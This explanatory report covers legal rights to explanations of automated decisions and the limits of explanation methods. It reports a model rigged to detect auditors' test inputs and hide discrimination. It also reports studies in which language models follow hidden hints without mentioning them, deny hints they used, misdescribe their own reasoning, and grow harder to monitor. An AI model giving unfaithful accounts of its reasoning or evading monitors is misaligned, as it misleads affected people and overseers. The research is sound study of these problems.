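The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), except those in point 2, which are safety components of critical infrastructure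 such as road traffic and the water supply. The uses it covers include credit scoring, recruitment, decisions to dismiss workers, school admissions, public benefits, and life and health insurance.

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 is narrower but simpler to apply. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for an explanation whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data.

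| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, which the person considers harmful | A credit assessment that involves automated processing |
| If a person makes the final decision | Usually not covered, unless they draw strongly on an automated score | Covered | Covered |
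| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The organisation that uses the AI system (the "deployer") | The lender |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
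| Applies from | May 2018 | August 2026 on its wording, but possibly December 2027 in practice | 20 November 2026, through national laws |

Article 86 covers more kinds of decision than the GDPR right, but it may require less detail about the model. A bank could tell an applicant that it refused her because its AI system gave her a low score and an employee also considered her short employment history. This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was low. The wording of Article 86 doesn't clearly require the bank to explain the score. The GDPR does, because it covers the logic involved in the processing.

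The new rights don't entirely close the gap that worried the CJEU in the SCHUFA case. The directive makes the lender responsible for the explanation, but a lender that bought the score from an agency may not know how the agency calculated it. Such a lender will have to obtain that information from the agency, probably by contract. Under Article 86, it could be unclear whether a bank that buys only a score is using the AI system or only the agency is.

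CK might gain little from either law. A monthly phone contract usually involves paying for a continuing service, not receiving credit, so the directive probably wouldn't cover her. The AI Act does cover credit scoring, but she would have to establish whether the phone operator was the deployer. Her GDPR right against the agency would still be the most direct route to an explanation.

The last paragraph of Article 86 makes the new right apply only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide it, although the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* describes the right as cumulative with Article 22 of the GDPR. In lending, the right may therefore add little to the GDPR and the credit directive. It should matter more in employment, education and public benefits, where a person often makes the final decision and no equivalent of the credit directive exists.

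### Does Article 86 already apply?

The AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

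Article 86 already applies, according to the wording of the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The timetable keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

Article 86 applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems. Article 6(2) classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk, but it is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so it doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk and Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already published.

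Both arguments are reasonable, though the bank's seems somewhat stronger. Article 6 also contains exceptions for listed systems that pose no significant risk, and it would be odd to apply the list without the exceptions. Banks also need information from the makers of AI systems to explain what those systems do, and the makers' duty to supply it has been postponed too. But lawmakers postponed other provisions and did not postpone Article 86. A court may have to settle the question, so applicants would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

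The European Parliament and Council clarified a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date. Organisations can keep using the same type and model without additional obligations as long as its design doesn't change significantly. If this exemption covers the duty to explain, a bank could keep an old scoring model outside Article 86 for years. The GDPR right has no such exception for old models.

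The July regulation doesn't amend the GDPR, but in November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewriting Article 22. The new version would list when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. That would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it wouldn't by itself remove the right to have them explained. The proposal has no legal effect unless Parliament and the Council adopt it, so the CJEU's reading of the existing Article 22 still stands.

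### The fine on Uber

Reuters reported in August 2026 that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers' accounts without adequately informing them. The fine is the largest so far for automated decisions under the GDPR and the second-largest under the GDPR overall, but the case had little to do with how to explain a model. It began with a French complaint and concerned events from 2018 to 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

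Uber had temporarily suspended some drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, for example because they had seemingly taken detours to raise the fare or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. The authority also found that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Its deputy chair said that drivers had suddenly lost their income, without warning or human involvement.

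Uber denies it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says its suspensions were usually brief, its policies include human review, and drivers can dispute a suspension. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber says it will appeal, and courts often reduce or overturn large fines of this kind after several years. A Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

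The decision's reported findings concern missing information and missing human review, not heatmaps, counterfactuals or any other method of explanation. It is easy to tell a driver that he was deactivated for low ratings, but that would not have given him a human review. If his rating was low because passengers were prejudiced against him, he would need someone at Uber with the authority to investigate and restore his account. An explanation alone therefore does not satisfy the law. Under Article 22, the explanation comes with rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and it is useful largely because it helps people exercise those rights.

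### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR right, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required lenders to give specific main reasons when they refuse credit. This duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, so within lending it is broader than Article 22. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. It withdrew them in 2025, but the statute and its implementing regulation remain in force. Colorado's 2026 statute on automated decisions also covers areas such as employment and housing, and requires organisations to tell people about the system's role in a decision against them. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in 2025 it relaxed its version of Article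 22. Organisations there can now automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, provided they inform people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. British law still gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the CJEU's 2025 judgment when they interpret those words, but don't have to follow it.

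## Can existing explanation methods meet the legal demand, and who is liable where they fail?

Under EU law, an explanation must help a person understand a decision well enough to contest it. The law doesn't prescribe a method, so lenders will probably use counterfactual explanations and feature attribution, which work with almost any model. A refused loan applicant couldn't reliably detect a lender's mistake from either one.

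Suppose the missed payment on her record belongs to another customer with the same name, and her real details would have earned a score of 1.4. Telling her that an income of 42,500 euros would have been enough is true, but it would not reveal this error. A list of contributions would have shown −0.5 for missed payments, and she could have objected at once.

Attribution does worse if the error is elsewhere. Suppose the missed payment is hers, but a clerk entered her income as 40,000 euros instead of 50,000. With the right income, she would have scored 1.3. If the lender measures contributions against a reference applicant who also earns 40,000, her income contributes zero, and she has no reason to check it. This time the counterfactual reveals the error, because she already earns more than the 42,500 it gives.

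| Error in the record | "An income of 42,500 would have been enough" | List of contributions (reference income 40,000) | Copy of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else's missed payment | Hides it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Income of 50,000 entered as 40,000 | Reveals it | Hides it | Reveals it |

The GDPR already entitles her to a copy of the record, and she can find both errors by reading it carefully. But the copy wouldn't show a fault in the model, such as a penalty for living in a particular district.

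### What a person needs in order to object

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar case. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it calculates that her debt is too high relative to her income. The bank may have copied a figure wrongly, used old data or calculated the ratio with the wrong formula. If it told her the ratio she needed, she could work out that hers was already low enough. But many counterfactuals are true, and nothing ensures that the bank gives her this one. Huang and Grote think it would be easier and safer for the bank to check its record with her. It would have to show her the ratio as well as the raw figures, or she might miss a mistake in the formula.

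They define contestability as giving people information they can use to demand the reversal of a decision. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Recourse, by contrast, means helping someone get a better decision next time. Most research on counterfactuals has been about recourse, so it favours changes that people can make, such as earning more. Someone who suspects discrimination needs to hear about changes they can't make. "You would have got an interview if you were white" is useless as advice, but it could be enough to trigger a review, even if race wasn't the main reason for the rejection.

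It is also hard to know which of these statements to check. Suppose a hiring model gives a bonus only to white men. A black woman would get the bonus only if both her race and her sex were different, so checking either change alone would not reveal the discrimination. With five protected characteristics, each with one alternative, there are 31 combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

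Even the right counterfactual may not be enough. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. A counterfactual might have shown that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would still have had to show that his illness had lowered the result and didn't affect his work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support his claim about his work, but another applicant with the same result might not.

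In a hypothetical example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have if he ate meat. Linking a vegan diet to fatigue is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the link probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction only if he knows that the link depends on low iron and that thalassaemia tends to raise his.

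### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model, up to a limit. Behm could have asked about his personality test and then about his race. An institution could no longer select only the true statements that suited it, and people could use what they know about their own lives.

Whether this would help the loan applicant depends on how she asks. If she starts from the lender's record and changes one entry, she probably won't ask about missed payments, because she doesn't know there is one on file. If she enters all her real details from scratch, the model will approve her, and she will know something in the record is wrong. This test works well with three inputs, but she couldn't fill in the form if there were a hundred, including some that only a credit agency can calculate.

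The limit on questions is there to protect the model and other people's data. If the lender returned scores, the applicant could work out all three weights in its formula with three questions, changing one input at a time. If it returned only "approved" or "refused", she would learn less from each question but could still work out a good deal with enough of them. A strict limit protects the lender's formula but makes it more likely that she will run out of questions before finding the fault.

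People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who knows all his habits but not which one matters. They suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help people choose their questions. This would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable. Their proposal also gives up the main attraction of counterfactuals, that a company could produce them cheaply and automatically.

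### What one explanation reveals about the rest of the model

An applicant may also want to know whether an explanation will still hold next year, when her circumstances have changed a little. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies what an explanation adds to what a person already knows. A faithful explanation may add nothing. For example, "We refused you because your score was too low" is faithful, but the applicant already knew that.

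Their test starts with all the models that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. Her score rules out every model that would have given her a different one. The explanation rules out models that would have given her the same score but a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the remaining models are less complex as a group:

R(models that fit the score and the explanation) < R(models that fit the score)

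R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a group of models can fit random noise:

R = average of [largest value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢf(xᵢ) among the models f in the group]

To calculate R, we take n applicants at random and toss a coin for each to set σᵢ to +1 or −1. We then find the model in the group whose scores f(xᵢ) best match these signs, and average how well it matches over many repetitions. If scores run from −1 to 1, a group that can match any pattern of signs has an R of 1. A group with only one model has an R of 0, because a fixed model matches random signs no better than chance.

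Suppose the applicant knows that the score depends only on income and follows a straight line. If the lender tells her the slope, she can draw the whole line through her own score. Only one model remains, so R falls to 0 and the explanation is informative. If she instead knows only that the score changes smoothly with income, the lender can tell her the slope at her own income, but the curve could bend in any direction just beyond that point. The remaining models can still match any pattern of signs among other applicants, so R stays at 1 and the explanation is uninformative.

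Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals are also uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Explanations become informative when people know that the model is simple enough, for example that its output can't change too sharply or that its decision tree has only a few levels. They also become informative when the provider guarantees that an explanation holds for everyone in a region around the applicant. Without such information, Günther and colleagues consider current explanations of single decisions "meaningless" and find it hard to imagine that they would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act.

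That goes too far for some legal challenges. "You would have got the loan if you were a man" describes how the model treats one hypothetical applicant. If the model is complex, this explanation reveals very little about how the model treats anyone else, so it would probably fail the test. But a woman could still use it to demand a review. The mathematical result is a bigger problem for someone who wants to use an explanation to plan, because she will probably never match the hypothetical applicant exactly.

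### Explanation cards

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her the loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. She assumes that the higher income won't count against her and that being two years older won't matter. She probably also assumes that $15,000 would be at least as good as $14,000. Any of these assumptions might be false for a complex model, and the bank's suggestion would still be a correct counterfactual.

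An explanation card pairs an explanation with the conditions under which it holds. In an example based on German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account and save 100 marks. The advice also holds for larger amounts, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans don't affect it, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The card also shows when advice holds only in a tiny range of circumstances.

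The team also designed a card for doctors who see SHAP values. A plot of these values might show that age contributes more to the predicted risk of heart disease in older patients. Because inputs can interact, the model might still give a 43-year-old patient a lower risk if he were older. For example, if age's contribution rises by 0.2 but the contribution of chest pain during exercise falls by 0.3, the predicted risk falls by 0.1. His doctor would naturally conclude from the plot that the risk would rise. The card shows how much the prediction changes when only the age changes, so she can tell whether the plot is misleading.

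These cards would help someone decide what to do next, but they don't show whether the original decision was wrong. The lender could truthfully guarantee its applicant a loan at any income of at least 42,500 euros, as long as her debt doesn't rise and she misses no more payments. Only the word "more" would hint at the other customer's missed payment. She also has to trust the lender's calculations, because the lender produces the card. Günther and colleagues support their proposal with theorems and examples, and leave it to future studies to test whether people who read the cards misinterpret explanations less often.

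### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten common methods. They concluded that an explanation under Article 86 should include the factors that influenced the output and no others, change little when the input changes little, and be short. It should also be reasonably hard to manipulate. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on these properties and combined the ratings. The results for three methods, with 1.00 as the highest possible score, follow from the published ratings and weights:

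| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE (finds several counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME (fits a simple formula to similar cases) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranked first among the ten methods. DiCE lost most of its points on robustness because a second run can produce different counterfactuals for the same person.

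Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The ratings are expert judgements based on the literature. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers changed every one. The ratings also don't measure whether a person could use the explanation to spot an error or contest a decision. A method could therefore get the highest score and still not serve the purpose that the Court of Justice gave the right to explanation.

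Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues were more pessimistic in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), which looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, product liability and the duties of people who manage a company for others. Each area of law called for explanations with different properties, and existing methods didn't fully satisfy any of them. The main weaknesses were that explanations could be incorrect and the methods gave no good indication of how far to trust them.

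### When the lender would rather not explain

An engineer looking for a fault wants an accurate explanation, but a lender that fears a lawsuit may want one that nobody can challenge. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc methods unsuitable for most legal purposes.

A lender can mislead applicants without saying anything false, because a complex model has no single correct explanation. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction about one person, based on 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large share to the first input, while DiCE, used here to produce an attribution, gave the largest share to the ninth. A lender could try several methods and send the applicant the result that was hardest to contest. It could also adjust a method's settings or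 choose a convenient reference group. In the loan example, changing the reference income from 30 to 50 changes the sign of income's contribution. If several models are equally accurate, the lender could pick the one whose explanations look least suspicious.

A dishonest lender could also build a discriminatory model that LIME and SHAP make look harmless, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both methods test a model on artificial applicants, who often have odd combinations of features, such as being 20 years old with 25 years in the same job. Suppose the lender wants to refuse all women. Its program can detect the artificial applicants and judge them by an innocent formula based on income and debt, while refusing all real women. The explanations then mostly describe the innocent formula.

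Slack and colleagues tried this with data on criminal defendants, crime in American communities and German loan applicants. The models based their decisions on race or sex, but the explanations often gave more importance to an irrelevant input. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP, but its success against SHAP is still hard to reconcile with the 4 out of 5 that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP for resistance to manipulation.

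An auditor could defeat this trick by sending the lender two realistic applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Both would look real to the detector, so the lender would approve the man and refuse the woman. This tests the decisions directly, without needing an explanation. Bordt and colleagues recommend such tests because anyone with enough access to check an explanation properly can usually test the model instead.

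The court check from the Dun & Bradstreet case can expose a false explanation but is less useful against a true one that was carefully chosen. For example, the statement about an income of 42,500 euros would pass the check.

### Readable models, reasons or audits

Bordt and colleagues argue that neither explanations nor regulation can fully align a company's interests with the public's while the company uses a black box. If lawmakers want to leave the company no discretion, they should forbid black boxes and require models that people can read. This would work well for the loan applicant, who could put her own figures into the lender's formula, get 1.4 and know that the refusal was wrong.

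Lenders would lose their trade secrets under such a rule, and some applicants would learn to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. The loss of accuracy might be small, since readable models often do well on tables of financial data. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), banks already tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough. But they use this simplicity mainly for their own development work, and customers may not understand a model that a bank's statisticians can read.

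Górski thinks the law should require a justification. A justification gives the facts and the legal or contractual grounds that support a result, while an explanation describes how a system reached it. We expect a judge to give reasons that an appeal court can examine, not to describe what happened in her brain. A Polish judge who consults an expert can't justify a ruling just by saying that the expert reached that conclusion. Górski argues that a bank, similarly, shouldn't be able to rely on "the model gave you a low score".

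A justification would probably have helped the loan applicant, because the bank would have had to state the missed payment as a fact. It would also have had to defend its choice of factors. The Consumer Credit Directive requires a credit assessment to use relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, so a bank would struggle to justify refusing someone because of their friends on a social network. A SHAP value for that factor would show how much it affected the decision, but not whether the bank was allowed to use it.

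A bank could write a good justification for a decision it made for other reasons. Górski recounts that in *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, an American sentencing case, the courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS program because the decision had a separate rationale. But a separate rationale doesn't show how much the score influenced the judge. Górski also suggests that language models could draft justifications for banks, but warns that they can invent facts. A justification therefore has to match the procedure the bank actually used. The Court of Justice already requires this of an explanation, and requiring both an explanation and a justification works better than requiring either alone.

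Neither would reliably uncover discrimination across thousands of decisions, because each applicant sees only her own. Outside auditors could find it without a new explanation method, by comparing groups or sending matched applications. But they could find that a lender treats men and women equally and still miss that one customer's payment was entered on another customer's record. The applicant harmed by that error needs to see her record and the facts that counted against her, and to reach someone at the bank who can correct them, which doesn't require a new explanation method either.

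### Who pays when a black box causes harm?

Samek and colleagues also doubted that courts and lawmakers could satisfactorily decide who is responsible for a wrong decision while the system is a black box. EU product liability law now determines who is responsible in some of the most serious cases. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have been liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. But the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which can be very hard if nobody understands how the product works.

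Directive (EU) 2024/2853 keeps this basic rule but makes proof easier. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

Suppose a company sells software that advises hospitals which pneumonia patients to admit. It recommends sending an asthmatic home, and she suffers permanent lung damage. She sues the company in a court that applies the new rules:

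- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for asthmatics. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
- If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software is defective. It also does so if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
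- Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of this kind is typical of such a defect.
- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that what it presumes is likely.

The last rule deals most directly with black boxes. According to the directive's recitals, a claimant who invokes it in a case about AI doesn't have to explain the system's specific characteristics or how these make the proof harder. The patient could instead show that the software had sent other asthmatics home and that an unusual number of them had become seriously ill. She could obtain this evidence about the software's behaviour without knowing why it rated asthmatics as low-risk.

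The company can rebut each presumption, and might do so by explaining what the software did and why the patient would have been harmed anyway. A manufacturer that can't explain its product therefore has fewer ways to defend itself. The company can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries may limit this defence. Courts will have to decide how it applies to a fault hidden in a neural network. It would be a weak defence for the asthma pattern, since researchers found a similar one in the 1990s.

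This shows that the law can assign responsibility without an explanation, by deciding who loses when nobody can provide one. The patient still needs some evidence, and compensation can't undo the damage to her lungs, so the rule doesn't replace testing the software before hospitals use it. The rule concerns the manufacturer's liability, and national law determines whether the hospital or the doctor is also liable.

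This directive does not help the refused loan applicant, because it covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination alone. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims based on someone's fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

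She may have a claim under the GDPR, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. If the lender broke this rule and she suffered damage as a result, it must compensate her unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. She would have to show that another customer's missed payment was on her record and that this harmed her, but she would not have to show how the scoring model worked.

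In discrimination cases, EU law shifted the burden of proof long before machine learning became common. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, employees of a Danish company couldn't tell how it calculated their pay supplements, but the figures showed that women earned less than men on average. The Court of Justice ruled that when a pay system is completely opaque and a woman shows a lower average for women across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. The women could therefore bring their case without an explanation of the system, though the employer might need to provide one to win.

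## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning serve as the explanation?

The models that Samek and colleagues had in mind in 2017 produced a label or a score, so explaining their outputs required a separate method. A language model can write its reasons itself. If a lender asked one to assess the loan applicant, it might recommend refusing her and explain that her income is modest and she has missed a payment. She could understand this at once, but most people could not understand a list of SHAP values so quickly.

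A language model's account of its reasoning may not explain its decision, because reasons can be plausible, meaning that they convince a reader, without being faithful to what the model computed. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many good explanations, so they can easily produce plausible reasons. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) compares a model's written steps to a tutor's explanation to a student. A tutor can give a sound explanation of an answer even if he looked it up in the back of the book.

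Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer. A chain of thought can affect the answer because it comes first, and the model takes in what it has already written each time it adds a word. This makes it the better candidate for a faithful explanation, and most of the research is about it.

### Testing with a hint

Researchers can't tell whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful just by reading it, but they can test it by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the account reflects the change.

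Suppose researchers ask a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars or (D) Saturn. The model writes that Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours and correctly answers B. Then they ask again and add, "A professor thinks the answer is D." This time the model writes that gas giants spin fast and that Saturn takes only about ten and a half hours, and it answers D. Both statements are true, and someone who saw only this second text might well accept it. But the researchers added only the professor's opinion, which the text doesn't mention.

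Researchers test many questions because a model may answer the same question differently on another run, so a single switch could be chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions after the hint is added, and its written reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, or 25%. If 20 of the switches would have happened without the hint, only about 180 were due to it, and the rate rises to 50 in 180, or 28%.

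Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman ran the original experiment in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls it the foundational demonstration for modern language models. In one version, the researchers reordered the answer options in a prompt's sample questions so that the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for a new question too, but their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

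Two years later, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to write long chains of thought. They added hints that pointed to wrong answers, and the models often followed the hints without mentioning them, as *Reasoning for No Reason* describes. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its text mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave an answer that depended on one.

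*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Young tested 12 models of very different sizes in 2026 and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These figures are not evidence of progress since 2025, because using different hints or scoring rules can change the rate a good deal. The same paper cites an experiment in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. This is not very surprising, since such a reward is the same whether or not the text describes how the model found the answer.

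Other tests don't need a hint:

| What researchers do | What suggests that the text is unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Ask whether X is larger than Y, then whether Y is larger than X | The model answers "yes" both times, with a different argument for each |
| Cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake | The answer stays the same |
| Train the model to forget one of its written steps | The answer stays the same |

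Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions like those in the first row and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so. The tests that damage a step are harder to interpret, because a model's answer will also stay the same if it notices the inserted mistake and corrects it. Still, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that damage to the text stops affecting the answer about 70 to 85% of the way through, so the answer no longer depends on the steps after that point.

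### Left out, or wrong?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete texts as unfaithful. A language model does a huge number of calculations in parallel, and any account in ordinary sentences has to omit most of them. On questions that take several steps to answer, many of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when allowed to generate more text.

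A text could fail one test and pass another. The professor's opinion may have led the model to produce arguments in favour of Saturn, and those arguments may then have led it to D. If researchers deleted the sentence about Saturn's speed and the answer went back to B, that sentence was part of how the model reached its answer. The text would be accurate about that step but would leave out the professor's opinion, which started the argument.

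This is a good reason to be careful with the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the reader much. The test counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, so the hint isn't a minor factor that an explanation can safely omit. A student deciding whether to believe D needs to know about the professor, and an applicant needs to know if their surname changed the decision. Incompleteness also doesn't excuse a false statement that there was no hint.

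### What a model can put into words

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of its reasoning directly with its internal activity. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once, one to estimate the rough size of the sum and the other to determine that the last digit was 5, and combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. The model had probably learned the explanation from human writing and developed its own method separately, and nothing in its training required the two to match.

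Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigated which internal states a model can report at all. A language model processes text in layers, and the last layer's activity determines the next word. The researchers measured how a small change at an earlier layer affects the last one:

J = average of ∂(activity in the last layer) / ∂(activity in the earlier layer)

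The researchers averaged over 1,000 texts to find what the model's internal activity tends to make it write across contexts. Applying the resulting average, J, to the activity at a given moment produces a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write, now or later. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

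For a typical concept, this reportable part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the activity representing that concept. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping one item for another in the reportable part alone put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping only the rest of the activity did so in 5%.

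A model may also use information without going through the part of its activity that it can report. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and changed "Spanish" to "French" in that part. The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Results were similar for the other seven passages.

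In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about equally long. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared among the reportable words. Numbers appeared there only when the researchers asked for the length, which the model then gave correctly. Its report therefore came through a different route from the one that had determined the line break.

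The method finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it may underestimate how much of the model's activity is reportable. But the findings make the addition example less puzzling. Even an honest model could not describe how it adds if its method of adding never reaches the part of its activity that it can put into words.

### When a model has to write things down

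Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that it can mislead people by seeming transparent. The hint tests and the addition example are good evidence that it isn't sufficient. It isn't necessary either, because researchers can also examine a model's internal activity.

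Korbak and colleagues are more hopeful in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They agree that the text is imperfect, but argue that a model can't do hard enough tasks without it. The spider question takes only two steps, which fit easily into one pass through the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also watched Claude Opus 4.5 calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. The number 21 reached the top of the list about 70% of the way through the layers, followed by 42 a little later and 49 at the end. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough calculation won't fit in one pass. The model then has to write down an intermediate result, which anyone can read, and continue from there.

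When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the reportable part of Sonnet 4.5's activity, its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. The written steps seem to have replaced work the model would otherwise have had to do internally.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they are considering different tasks. A model can take a professor's word for something, or mark down an applicant because of her surname, in a single step that needs no writing. It can also write out a long calculation in full and still omit the reason it favoured one answer from the start. Reading chains of thought is therefore more likely to reveal a plan with hundreds of steps than a prejudice.

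This is partly why researchers also study monitorability, or how well a reader can tell from the text what a model is doing. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its text omits a key factor. Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models this way fragile, since new training methods could make written reasoning less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

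The risk that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones matters more for some readers than for others. A scientist can check a written proof, an engineer can test a suspicious sentence, and an approver can reject a model whose text reveals a dangerous plan. A refused loan applicant is in the worst position. EU law entitles her to learn what the lender actually did with her data, but if the model cites a missed payment, she can't rerun it with that missed payment removed to check whether it was the real reason, and a fluent, sensible explanation gives her little reason to ask.

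### Reading the agents' reasoning after an attack

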